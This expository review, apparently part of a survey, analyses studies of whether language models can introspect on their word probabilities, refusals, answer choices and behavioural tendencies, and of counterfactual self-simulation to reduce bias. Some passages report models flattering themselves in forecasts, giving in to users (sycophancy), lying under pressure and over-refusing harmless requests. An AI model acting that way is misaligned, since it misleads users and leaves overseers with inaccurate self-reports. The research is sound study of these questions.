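Re-answering could explain part of this pattern. In the word tasks, the simplest prompt ends with the unfinished sentence, so a model can answer by continuing the text without using the question. Its answer will then match its ordinary prediction without being a report of it. When the question comes last, continuing the quoted sentence no longer produces an answer. In the sentence comparisons, the model also has to match labels to sentences, because it must reply "1" or "2". Robinson and colleagues had found that an instruction-tuned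 Curie model could hardly match letters to options.

Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a metalinguistic prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge. They compare this to linguists' distinction between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what the speaker does on a given occasion). The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction for language models, arguing that more time helps people correct a slip but doesn't help a model. Hu and Levy reply that models can also correct errors if they are given worked examples or write out their reasoning.

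Prompts can be more accurate than probabilities, however. In a small test of davinci-003 in Mandarin, the better sentence was identified about 80% of the time with prompts and about 60% with probabilities. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may judge a Chinese sentence more accurately after processing some Chinese text, which the prompts supplied.

### Small models and hard questions

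A model may fail to report its probabilities because answering the question requires other abilities that it lacks. Developmental psychologists have the same problem when they test children. Infants of six to nine months look towards objects that someone names, long before they can say the names themselves, so a test that requires speech would miss what they know. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, call such extra requirements task demands. These differ from the difficulty of the skill being tested. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, whereas turning the sums into stories adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic.

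Hu and Frank tested 13 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned. One task was to predict the last word of a passage, and another was to choose the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair. Reading the models' word probabilities generally gave better results than asking the models questions, and the difference shrank as models got larger. It also shrank during training. They tested OLMo 7B at ten stages of training, and its results on word prediction soon stopped improving much when they read the probabilities but kept improving when they asked the model for the word.

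The evidence is stronger for word prediction than for grammar, where the effect of size was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Two model families scored close to chance on the grammar questions at every size tested, so the difference didn't shrink for them. Still, the results suggest that a mismatch in a small model is poor evidence about self-knowledge, because a fair test needs models that can handle the questions.

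### Twenty-one models and two scores

Song, Hu and Mahowald took up this problem in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They tested 21 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and no training in self-prediction. For each pair of sentences S_1 and S_2, they calculated two scores. The direct score is the difference between the log probabilities:

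ΔDirect = log P(S_1) − log P(S_2)

The other score, ΔMeta, measures how strongly the model prefers S_1 when asked. In prompt p_1, S_1 is option 1, and in prompt p_2 the order is reversed:

ΔMeta = ½ [log P("1"|p_1) − log P("2"|p_1) + log P("2"|p_2) − log P("1"|p_2)]

Averaging over both orders cancels a model's preference for one of the numbers. Suppose a model gives "1" a probability of 80% and "2" 20% when S_1 is option 1, and 60% and 40% when S_2 is option 1. It favours option 1 both times, but more strongly when that option is S_1. With natural logarithms, the two differences are 1.39 and −0.41. Their average, ΔMeta, is 0.49, a mild preference for S_1.

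Song and colleagues used eight prompts for the grammar test. Five showed both sentences and asked for a choice, and three asked about one sentence at a time. Some asked which sentence was better or more grammatical, while others asked which one the model would be more likely to produce. They kept 294 of the 1,048 pairs for the main analysis, those on which at least 5% of the models disagreed. If every model prefers the same sentence, the pair can't be used to test whether a model's report fits its own probabilities better than it fits another model's.

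All the models chose the grammatical sentence more often than chance, both when Song and colleagues read the word probabilities and when they asked the models questions. Models below 70 billion parameters did better by the first method, and larger ones did better by the second. A failure to understand the questions therefore can't fully explain the later results.

Although both methods were accurate, they agreed only weakly with each other. Two methods that are usually right will often agree by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

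κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of pairs on which the methods agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the models scored around 0.25. If both methods were right 85% of the time, for example, they would agree on 74.5% of the pairs by chance, and a kappa of 0.25 would mean that they actually agreed on about 81%. Each method would then get wrong only a little over a third of the pairs that the other got wrong. If a model consulted its probabilities to answer the question, the two methods should get far more of the same pairs wrong.

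### A model resembles itself most

A model's reports may agree only weakly with its own probabilities and still fit them better than they fit other models' probabilities. Similarity alone could explain this advantage, because similar models have similar probabilities and a model is most similar to itself. Song and colleagues therefore tested whether the advantage was larger than similarity would predict. They measured similarity as the correlation between two models' direct scores, which is 1 when a model is compared with itself.

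The table shows two possible outcomes for a model A. All its numbers are invented.

| Whose probabilities | Similarity to A | Fit with A's reports if only similarity matters | Fit with a self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| A's near-twin | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| A model of the same family | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| An unrelated model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the third column, the fit falls steadily as the models become less similar to A, so A's reports fit its own probabilities best because A is most similar to itself. An experimenter who compared A only with the unrelated model would find that A's reports fit its own probabilities twice as well, and might mistake this for privileged access. In the last column, A's fit of 0.35 is far above the 0.20 we would expect from the other three models. Song and colleagues would count this as evidence of introspection.

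The study tested for a self-advantage with a regression that predicts how well model A's reports fit model B's probabilities, based on how similar the two models are and how they are related (for example, as base and instruction-tuned versions of one model). If A had a self-advantage, its reports would fit other models' probabilities less well than those models' similarity to A predicts. On the grammar test, the fit did not differ significantly from the prediction for nearly identical models or for base and instruction-tuned partners, and it was slightly better than predicted for more distant models. Reports fit probabilities poorly throughout, with no correlation above 0.25 on the 294 pairs, even when both came from the same model.

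### Predicting the last word

Judging grammar might require more sophisticated introspection than reporting a prediction, so Song and colleagues repeated the test with single words. They made four sets of 1,000 items. Each item had the beginning of a text and two possible last words, and the direct score was the difference between the words' log probabilities.

The first set came from important Wikipedia articles, which the models had very likely seen in training. In one item, the options for ending a sentence about Van Gogh "proposing" are "marriage" and "fielder". The second set came from news published in late October 2024, after the training data for most of the models ended. The third consisted of the news sentences with every word replaced by another of the same part of speech, making them nonsense with roughly normal grammar. The fourth consisted of random words.

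The models were nearly always right on the ordinary texts. This makes a self-advantage harder to find, because when a model's reports and probabilities both follow the right answer, they also resemble those of every other accurate model. The nonsense and the random words have no right answer, so results on them can depend more on a model's own preferences. Song and colleagues found no self-advantage on any of the four sets.

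The strictest comparison was among OLMo models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each size had versions trained on the same data in different random orders, and a final model that averaged their weights. The table shows how well a model's reports fit the other OLMo models' probabilities on average, and how much the fit changed when the probabilities were its own.

| Test | Average correlation with other OLMo models | Difference for the model itself |
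|---|---|---|
| Grammar, 294 pairs | 0.145 | −0.011 |
| Grammar, all pairs | 0.362 | +0.001 |
| Wikipedia | 0.354 | +0.007 |
| News | 0.395 | +0.003 |
| Nonsense | 0.155 | +0.006 |
| Random words | 0.180 | +0.008 |

None of the differences is statistically significant.

### A difficulty with the control

The similarity control can fail to detect a model that really does report its own probabilities. Suppose A's reports follow its probabilities with some random error, so that the two correlate at r. If another model's probabilities correlate with A's at ρ, and the error is unrelated to either model's probabilities, then A's reports will correlate with the other model's probabilities at r × ρ. With r = 0.20, this produces the third column of the invented table, where only similarity seems to matter. Even flawless reports would give correlations of 1.00, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.50, which lie on a straight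 line when plotted against similarity, so the regression would show no self-advantage after controlling for similarity.

Comparing a model directly with its twin avoids this problem, but the expected advantage, r × (1 − ρ), is small when the twins are very similar. If r is 0.18 and the twins' probabilities correlate at ρ = 0.95, the expected advantage is 0.009, about as large as the non-significant difference for random words. In the grammar test, the real twins' similarity did not differ significantly from 1.

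The missing self-advantage is therefore weaker evidence against privileged access than it first appears, but other results from the same experiments still count against privileged access. If a model could read its own probabilities well and put them into words, its reports should correlate with them at far more than 0.25. The reports also correlated more strongly with unrelated models' probabilities than this explanation predicts. Estimates from the published regressions for the 294 pairs put the correlation between unrelated models' direct scores at only about 0.2, and the correlation between a model's reports and its own probabilities at about 0.13. Reports based only on a model's own probabilities should then have correlated with an unrelated model's probabilities at about 0.03, but the actual figure was about 0.10. Most of the information in the reports thus seems to be knowledge that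 different models share, such as which sentences are good English.

### What the result means for trained self-prediction

The similarity argument offers another explanation for part of Binder and colleagues' evidence. Llama may have predicted its own behaviour better than GPT-4o did because Llama is the model most like Llama, and their experiment included no other model similar enough to test this. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) has the same limitation. It reports that models' explanations of their own behaviour help to predict it better than other models' explanations do, but those other models came from different families.

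The two sets of findings are compatible, because the models in Binder and colleagues' study also had little or no self-advantage before training, and Song and colleagues tested only models without that training. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a null result can't exclude introspection in other settings, such as larger closed models. Their near-twins had at most 13 billion parameters, below the size at which models did better when asked.

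Sentence probabilities may also be unusually hard for a model to report. A model computes a probability for each word as it reads, but it never needs the total for the sentence or the difference between two totals. By contrast, it has to select an answer such as "Fuji" in order to write it. The word-prediction test partly avoids this problem because it requires only the probabilities of two words at one position. Even so, a model that would write neither "stark" nor "crusader" after a string of nonsense does not ordinarily need to compare their probabilities.

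Many of the prompts weren't questions about the model. Only three of the eight in the grammar test were about what it would produce, and the main results average over all eight. If a model's answer is that one sentence is better English, but it assigns the other a higher probability, the answer isn't a mistake about the model. It may even be correct about grammar where the probabilities are misleading. The averages therefore test whether a model's judgments about language draw on its probabilities, a broader question than whether it can predict its own outputs.

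A defender of privileged access could also object to using twins as outsiders, because a near-twin has almost the same network as the model and so almost the same internal information, while an ordinary observer sees only inputs and outputs. If the model and its twin predict the target equally well, the information they use may still be unavailable to everyone else. Lindsey's explanation in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* is consistent with this objection, since twins would share most of the learned abstractions to which he attributes self-prediction. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), which compares models with outside models on reports of sampling temperature, requires only that the outsider have the same external information. A model that does no better than its twin doesn't fail that weaker standard.

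### Reading a sentence and producing it

Song and colleagues conclude that models use different knowledge to answer questions about language than to produce it. This could mean that the answers draw on what a model has read about language, and that only the probabilities reveal its real grasp of language. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, suggests instead that a model may use one kind of knowledge to interpret a sentence and another to produce it, much as people's comprehension differs from their speech.

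Pasternak tested 17 newer models on pairs of sentences that differ only in which word is emphasized. If Mary gave one book to her teacher, one to a friend and nothing to anyone else, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, while "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. He wrote 282 such pairs and marked the emphasis in eight ways, such as capitals and italics. Word probabilities were more accurate than chance for every model and more accurate than prompts for the smaller ones. But when asked to compare the two sentences, Gemma 4 31B chose the right one 95.3% of the time, far above the accuracy of its probabilities.

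Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom emphasise words unprompted, which distorts the probabilities of such sentences but matters less when the model only has to read them. To test this, he replaced the usual emphasis markers with random strings of symbols, which a model is even less likely to write. Accuracy fell more for probabilities than for comparisons, and the number of cases in which comparisons did significantly better rose from five to twelve.

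He measured how often each method was right, not whether the two agreed on particular pairs, so his results neither support nor refute privileged access. They do suggest a reason for the low agreement that doesn't imply the model's stated judgment is worse. On this account, a model asked which sentence it would produce has to predict what it would write using its ability to judge sentences it reads.

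### Teaching a model to report its probabilities

Training can make such reports much more accurate. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) fine-tuned LFM2.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer questions about its next-token probabilities at a chosen word earlier in the conversation. Training also changes those probabilities, so he recomputed the correct answers from the current model at every training step. The table compares the trained model with a baseline that always gives the most frequent correct answer for the same word and type of question.

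| Question | Baseline | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Which token had a given rank, such as third? | 9.1% | 38.2% |
| Which token was likeliest, apart from the one that followed? | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| How probable was the token that followed, in per cent? | 26.3% | 36.1% |
| What was the entropy, in bits? | 21.8% | 53.8% |

The model named tokens more reliably than it reported a token's exact probability, where it did only slightly better than the baseline. When training had changed the right answer, the model's reports mostly matched the new one, so it wasn't only repeating old facts about itself.

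A model that correctly reports its own word probabilities might still be re-answering the original question. When asked which word it had given the highest probability after "cat", it can reread the passage and work out what should come next, and any other capable model could do much the same. Geiping's baseline is a lookup table, not another model trained on the same answers. A stronger test would take two nearly identical OLMo models and train one to report its own probabilities and the other to report the first model's. The informative items would be those on which the two models' probabilities differ, because the model reporting on itself could do better there only by using something the other lacks.

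## Predicting one's own words and choices without training

Geiping had to train a model before it could report its probabilities with much accuracy. Most people who ask a model what it would say are using one without such training, so it matters how well ordinary released models do. On an early test, the token-prediction task in the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024), GPT-4o scored only 26% before Binder and colleagues trained it to predict itself. In later studies, models make more varied forecasts, and their accuracy ranges from worse than guessing to over 95%.

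### Word associations, refusals and difficulty

Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025), in *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, tested 15 models on three kinds of forecast. The association test used cards from the party game Taboo, which pair a target word with words people associate with it. A model first listed five words it associated with the target. In a new session, it was given the card's associated words and had to pick out the ones it had listed. The best model, o4-mini, classified about 63% of these words correctly.

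Ezra and colleagues compare this with a guessing baseline of 50%, but most of the offered words had not appeared in the models' lists. A model that always answered "no" would therefore have scored more than 50%, and perhaps more than 63%. The models instead said that far too many of the words had appeared. The question may have encouraged this, since asking which words appeared suggests that several did.

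Accuracy can also miss some real ability. Suppose 30 of 100 offered words were in a model's list, and the model answers "yes" to 28 of those 30 and to 35 of the other 70. It is right about 63 words, whereas always answering "no" would be right about 70. Yet it answers "yes" to 93% of the words in the list and only 50% of the others, so it can partly tell them apart. These numbers are invented, but they fit the high rate of false "yes" answers in the results. This ability might not depend on anything particular to the model, because anyone can guess that "apple" is more likely to bring up "fruit" than "computer". Ezra and colleagues didn't test whether one model could predict another's associations.

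The refusal test used about 1,000 requests, some of them about crime or danger. Each model predicted in one session whether its response would provide an answer, responded in a second, and judged in a third whether the response had provided one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions matched its later judgments only 32% of the time. Random guessing would score about 50%, so either the predictions were systematically wrong or many replies were in the wrong format, which Ezra and colleagues counted as errors.

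There is some evidence of a systematic error. In nearly all the models, most wrong forecasts predicted a refusal where the model then answered. The requests came from a collection designed to detect exaggerated caution, so many probably sound more dangerous than they are. A model that judges by how dangerous a request sounds would predict refusals for requests that it then answers.

In the difficulty test, models ranked four exam questions by how hard they would find them. A question counted as harder if the model got it wrong or, failing that, if it used more tokens to answer. The score was the share of pairs in the right order, so random ordering would score 50%. Larger models scored around 70% and smaller ones around 60%. Much of this success could come from knowing which questions are hard in general, because the questions ranged from geography to abstract algebra, and almost any model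 uses more tokens for a long calculation than for naming a capital city.

Ezra and colleagues also asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong, and to supply the correct answer. A small Llama model proposed "What is the capital of France?", explaining that it might choose Berlin, but it answered correctly when asked. A model could succeed by multiplying two primes and asking for a digit of one factor, since that question is easy to write and hard to answer. None of the models proposed a question like this.

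### Refusals that are easier to predict

Models predicted their own refusals much more accurately in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026). Four models predicted whether they would refuse 300 requests, each in three wordings, and then responded to the same requests in fresh conversations. The requests covered ten topics, such as weapons and fraud, and five levels of harmfulness. The table groups the requests by how often the model refused the different wordings.

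| Model | All requests | Refused 0–20% | Refused 20–40% | Refused 60–80% | Refused 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 98.8% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 93.8% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 96.4% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 68.7% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 98.9% |

The models did worst where a slight change of wording was enough to change their response, so some of those errors are unavoidable.

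High accuracy on this test doesn't require much self-knowledge either. The models refused only 0.3% of the borderline requests but 57% of those one level higher, which Gondil calls likely harmful. Without consulting any model, an outsider could predict a refusal for the top two levels and compliance for the rest. If the models never refuse the two mildest levels and always refuse the worst, this rule would be right about 93% of the time, as often as Sonnet 4 was. Gondil suggests that safety training gives models a representation of harm that they can consult. Even if so, a model that consulted it would be judging the request, as the outsider does.

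The result also depends on what counts as a refusal. Claude and GPT models often decline part of a request and help with the rest. The main analysis counts these partial refusals as refusals. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, while Llama's hardly changed. GPT-5.2 may have predicted its response well enough but counted partial refusals as refusals. In the earlier test, each model judged whether it had answered. This difference and the different requests make 32% and 95.7% very hard to compare.

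### The next few words

Introspect-Bench, by Naphade and colleagues, has a task that is closer to the formal requirement of consistency. A model sees a creative writing question and must immediately name, without written reasoning, the k-th word of the answer it would give at temperature 0. The word must match exactly, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. None of the ten models in the published results had been trained for the task. Llama 3.3 70B scored highest, at 60.4%, and Hermes 4 405B scored lowest, at 38.2%.

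How impressive this is depends on k. The main text gives a range from 1 to 10, but the appendix, which prints the exact prompts, says the researchers tested only the first, second and third words. The appendix is more plausible, because even after training, the models in Binder and colleagues' study correctly predicted the third word of their answers less than 9% of the time, and predicting the tenth would require a model to compose most of a sentence internally.

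Creative writing also often begins with stock phrases. A model that correctly predicts "Once" as the first word of its story can easily supply "upon" and "a". The example in the prompt shows the reply "The", a common first word, so a model could get some answers right by copying it. Naphade and colleagues report no baseline for always guessing the most common word in each position, and they don't give separate scores for the three words.

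They checked that different models answer the questions differently, so that a forecast couldn't succeed by giving the answer any model would give. For each question, they took the two most similar answers among 11 models and compared them by cosine similarity, a measure of likeness in meaning that equals 1 when it detects no difference. The average was 0.83, which is not obviously low. The measure also compares whole answers, and answers that differ overall can still share the detail being forecast, as when two quite different poems both begin with "In the".

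The benchmark's strongest claim is that models predict themselves better than other models predict them (p = 0.021). This p-value covers all four tasks together, so it doesn't establish an advantage on the word task. The other models also had no examples of the target's behaviour to learn from, unlike the other models in the experiments on trained self-prediction. The published prompt for the word task asks for the word that "you will output". If the other models got the same prompt, they were predicting their own words, and for this task the comparison shows only that two models write different things. The comparison also includes no near-identical models to control for similarity.

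The published table also has a row labelled "Self Introspection" that the text doesn't explain. Its figure for words is 54.6%, which isn't the average of the ten models (52.3%). This makes it slightly uncertain what the individual scores measure.

Re-answering is especially easy when the question is about the first word, because the model only has to start answering and put its first word in the reply. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a similar case in a thought experiment. Someone stimulates a model's neurons so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". Lindsey doesn't count this as introspective awareness, because the model need not have registered anything about its own state before producing the word. A model can correctly forecast "Once"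 in the same way. The third word is a better test, since the model has to skip two words that it would normally write first.

Two other tasks work backward from an output to what led to it. In one, a model gives clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess it. Every model scored above 90%, but good clues would help any reader, not just a copy of the model. In the other, a model is shown a text it wrote and picks the question that produced it from several paraphrases. Scores ranged from 36% to 61%. The main text describes five options but the printed prompt shows three, so chance could be 20% or 33%, and the lowest scores could be well above it or barely above it.

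### Forecasting a conclusion before reasoning

The remaining task concerns ethical dilemmas, and it could in principle separate self-knowledge from re-answering. Naphade and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 750 dilemmas with two options each, by combining six moral conflicts, such as loyalty against truth, with different relationships, settings and complications. They kept the 196 on which three models disagreed most. For each dilemma they collected three things from the tested model:

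- its immediate answer, as probabilities for options A and B
- a forecast, also without written reasoning, of the probabilities it would give after thinking step by step
- the probabilities it actually gave after thinking step by step, averaged over ten attempts

GPT-5.2's forecasts were closer to its reasoned answers than its immediate answers were, at each level of reasoning effort the researchers tried. If the model had just answered the dilemma again, its forecast would have been the same as its immediate answer. The researchers conclude that models have access to their long-term behaviour without having to act it out.

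They measured closeness by KL divergence. If p is the reasoned answer and q the forecast, then

KL(p‖q) = p_A ln(p_A / q_A) + p_B ln(p_B / q_B)

This is zero when p and q match, and it grows very fast when q gives a low probability to an outcome that is fairly likely under p, so it penalizes overconfidence heavily. The table uses an example in which a model's reasoned answer is 80% for A and 20% for B.

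| Forecast for A and B | KL divergence | Favours the right option? |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 0 | yes |
| 60% and 40% | 0.09 | yes |
| 50% and 50% | 0.19 | neither |
| 40% and 60% | 0.33 | no |
| 99% and 1% | 0.43 | yes |

A forecast of 50/50 contains no information about the model, but it scores much better than 99/1, even though 99/1 picks the right option. Even a forecast that leans the wrong way scores better than 99/1. So if GPT-5.2's immediate answers are confident and its forecasts are cautious, the forecasts will score better even without any self-knowledge. Caution would be natural here, because the forecasting prompt asks about a decision the model hasn't yet thought through.

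The researchers compared the two prompts inside Qwen3-32B, an open model, but the results don't settle this. At layer 60, the forecasting prompt spread the model's attention over more of the text. Transferring this attention pattern to the immediate answer accounted for 23.9% of the shift between the options in their example. They think the wider attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma, as written reasoning would. But the forecasting prompt is also longer, so the model has more text to spread its attention over. And a model that analyzes the dilemma more broadly would be answering it better, which is different from predicting its own answer.

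A fairer comparison would use only the dilemmas where reasoning reverses the model's immediate choice, and count how often the forecast matches the choice made after reasoning. Hedging wouldn't help on these dilemmas, and repeating the immediate choice would always be wrong. The comparison could also include a second model's forecasts of the same choices, since some dilemmas may prompt a first reaction that nearly every model abandons after reasoning.

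### What a model learns along with an answer

Naphade and colleagues also investigated where untrained self-prediction comes from. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 500 questions so that its answer to each had a particular first or second word, which they drew at random from a list of 50. The training included no questions about the model itself. They then asked the model questions like "What will my first word likely be?" and allowed it to reply only with words from the list. It named the right word much more often than it had before the training.

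Because the words were random, the model couldn't have worked them out from general knowledge of how assistants write. It had learned to respond to a question with a certain word, and it gave the same word when asked about its response. The researchers offer this as one explanation for how models predict themselves without being trained to.

This is good evidence for re-answering. The indirect question contains the direct one, so it can trigger the response the model has just learned, and the model could produce this result without representing the word as its own. Limiting the replies to 50 words makes this even easier, because the model can't give other answers that the indirect question might suggest. One could check this by asking the fine-tuned model which word it would be least likely to use first, or how a French poet would begin. If it still gave the learned word, it would be responding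 only to the quoted question.

### Acting on a forecast

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids the problem of verbal reports by testing whether models can use a forecast without stating it. In the Second Chance Game, a model sees a multiple-choice question it has already answered, with its answer removed. The prompt tells it, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and that it should choose a different one. To do so, the model has to work out what it chose before, because simply answering the question again would lead it to pick the same option.

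Models sometimes change their answers just because the wording around a question has changed. Ackerman therefore ran a neutral version, in which the prompt says that the old answer got lost and asks the model to choose again. If c is the share of answers that change in the game and n the share that change in the neutral version, the score is

(c − n) / (1 − n)

A model that changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game scores 0.375. One that always avoids its old answer scores 1. Many recent models scored above zero, but at best they changed their answers about half as often as they should have. An interim report on the same game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, had reported a best result of a quarter.

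A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, by picking an option it finds implausible, or by becoming more erratic. Random choice doesn't fit the results, because nearly all the models did better than chance on their second attempt at questions they had really got wrong. The table, which uses figures from the interim report, is relevant to the other two strategies. It shows how often changed answers went to the model's original second choice (33% by chance) and the change in entropy, which rises if the model becomes more erratic. GPQA is a set of hard science questions, and SimpleMC is a set of obscure factual ones.

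| Model | Second choice, GPQA | Second choice, SimpleMC | Entropy change, GPQA | Entropy change, SimpleMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.7% | 70.8% | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 73.1% | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| Grok 3 | 71.1% | 60.5% | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.9% | 60.6% | +0.19 | +0.30 |

All four mostly switched to their second choice rather than to an implausible option. But Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash became more erratic, which could explain some of their changes. In the later paper, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini passed every check on both sets of questions. All three are from OpenAI, and Ackerman suspects that something in the company's training is responsible.

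These are among the better results for untrained models, because the model has to compute its usual answer and then use it for something else. Still, it may not need to treat that answer as its own. If the prompt rules out the previous answer, a model can assume that the option that looks best is wrong and choose the next best. To test whether the word "your" matters, an experimenter could attribute the wrong answer to a different model known to prefer another option. A model with some idea of which model gave which answer should then avoid the option the other model prefers.

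All the models changed their answers far less than 75% of the time, the rate expected from a person who couldn't remember their first answer and had no preference among the four options. They also changed their answers more often when they had originally been uncertain, although a confident answer should be the easiest to reconstruct and avoid. (The interim report gives the opposite direction for this effect.) The instruction to change seems to compete with the model's preference and to succeed mainly when that preference is weak.

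In a second game, Ackerman tested whether models can estimate how likely they are to be right. A model could answer a question or leave it to a teammate whose record it had seen. Most models tended to answer the questions they had got right before, but the tendency was weak, with a correlation never above 0.3 after controls for visible signs of difficulty, such as length. Among models whose token probabilities are available, the decision to delegate correlated more strongly with the model's original uncertainty, at nearly 0.5 for the best. The models that did well in this game were often not the ones that did well in the other, so a model that can predict whether it will be right evidently can't always predict what it will say.

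### Length and coding habits

Predicting something about a whole answer is harder for models than predicting its first word or letter. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked small open models to estimate how many tokens their answers would have. Base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and chat models' estimates were only slightly better. Yet simple probes could predict the lengths quite well from the models' activations before they generated the first token of the answer.

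So the activations held useful information about length that the models didn't report. But the probes had an advantage, because Dong and colleagues trained them on examples with the correct lengths, while the models had to estimate without such training. A probe may also detect something simpler than a plan. If the activations represent that a prompt asks for an essay, a probe can learn that essays are long.

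Stronger models make similar mistakes about their habits. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely it was to use certain built-in functions, such as max, when writing a program to find how deeply brackets are nested. It forecast 92%, reasoning that max was the usual choice, but used one of those functions in only one of five attempts. It had reasoned about how programmers write such code rather than how it would write it.

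The scoring formula gives this forecast 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)², or 0.48, whereas a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.91. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a dummy predictor, which is based only on the model's overall pattern of behaviour and gives the same reply every time. The association test lacked this correction. By this stricter measure, the 18 models they tested had some skill at predicting themselves but were far from perfect, and generally stronger models were not always better at it.

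### Forecasting tendencies

*Strangers to Themselves* goes furthest beyond predicting single answers. Twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had to forecast how often they would do something in a given kind of situation, such as give up a correct answer about a particular school subject when a user objects. The study covers nine sets of behaviours, from sycophancy to lying under pressure. The table shows how well different predictions correlate with the measured rates.

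| Prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| The average of what other models predict about themselves from those questions | 0.35 |
| The average of how other models actually behave | 0.53 |

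Asking a model about itself predicted its behaviour no better than asking it about AI agents in general. The 0.35 for other models is slightly inflated relative to the single model's result, because averaging several forecasts cancels some of their errors. In a comparison without this problem, a model's forecasts correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with another model's at 0.25, so models had almost no advantage in predicting themselves. This was also true of the newest models, although the researchers can't rule out a small improvement.

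On sycophancy and several other tests, models differed from one another in ways that measurement error can't explain, so there were real differences to predict. Their forecasts mostly missed these differences, and the adjustments they made for themselves were flattering. For behaviours where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description predicted rates for themselves about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general.

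### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the models had to predict different things. A model can predict the first word of its answer by processing the quoted question as usual and reporting what comes out, but it can't do this to predict how often it gives in to users across a hundred conversations. *Strangers to Themselves* argues that a model can learn through training to report a feature of one answer, because that feature is present in the forward pass that produces the answer, whereas a rate across many situations isn't present in any single pass. The same distinction fits the results without training, where models did fairly well on opening words and on avoiding a previous answer, but badly on length, coding habits and general tendencies.

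Refusals seem to be an exception, since two Claude models predicted their own with accuracy above 90%. But a refusal depends largely on how harmful the request is, which a model can estimate from the prompt. When requests sound more harmful than they are, that estimate leads to wrong predictions. This would explain how predictions of refusals can be excellent in one study and worse than chance in another without any difference in the models' self-knowledge.

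The choice of comparison matters as much. Naphade and colleagues found a self-advantage over models that had learned nothing about the target, on open-ended tasks where models write different things. A model can gain an advantage on such tasks by answering the question again, because its new answer will be closer to its original one than another model's answer would be. In the study of tendencies, models relied on much the same picture of how an AI assistant behaves, and the advantage nearly vanished. The two findings are compatible if models have ready access to what they would say next but very little information about their general tendencies.

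That explanation still needs a test in which the same models make both kinds of forecast about the same behaviour. One could ask a model for the first word of its answer to each of a hundred questions, and then ask in a fresh conversation how many of those answers would begin with "The". A model that forecasts by re-answering should predict the individual words well and the total poorly. A model equally good at both would need information about its habits that it couldn't get by starting one answer.

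## What would you have answered without this information?

When an indirect question quotes the direct one, a model can work out its answer by answering the direct question again. That isn't enough when the model has to say what it would have decided with less information. Suppose a prompt describes a loan applicant as a Black woman, then asks what the model would have decided had it not known her race and gender. The direct question is the same case without those details, which the model has never seen in that form. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, asked two models such questions. They could get the true answers by giving the redacted cases to the same models in fresh conversations, which isn't possible with a person who already knows the details.

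### The cases and the measure

They used 65 scenarios in which someone must make a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or a promotion. "Yes" always favours the person. Each scenario appeared with every combination of two genders and four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white), for 520 prompts, and once with no race and the pronoun "they", for 65 more.

The scenarios come from an older set written by a language model. Christian and Mazor found that set unfit for this purpose. In a scenario about military recruits, the model had described 60-year-olds as "young", "older" or "elderly" depending on their race and gender. Christian and Mazor therefore wrote one template per scenario and changed only the demographic words and the grammar that depends on them.

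The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Both had to answer immediately with "yes" or "no", and the researchers recorded the log-odds, ln(p_yes / p_no). The gap is the absolute difference between the log-odds for the full case and the redacted case, averaged over the prompts.

| What the model was told about the full case | Qwen | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1.34 | 3.85 |
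| Do not discriminate by race or gender | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer only the redacted text, shown in the conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

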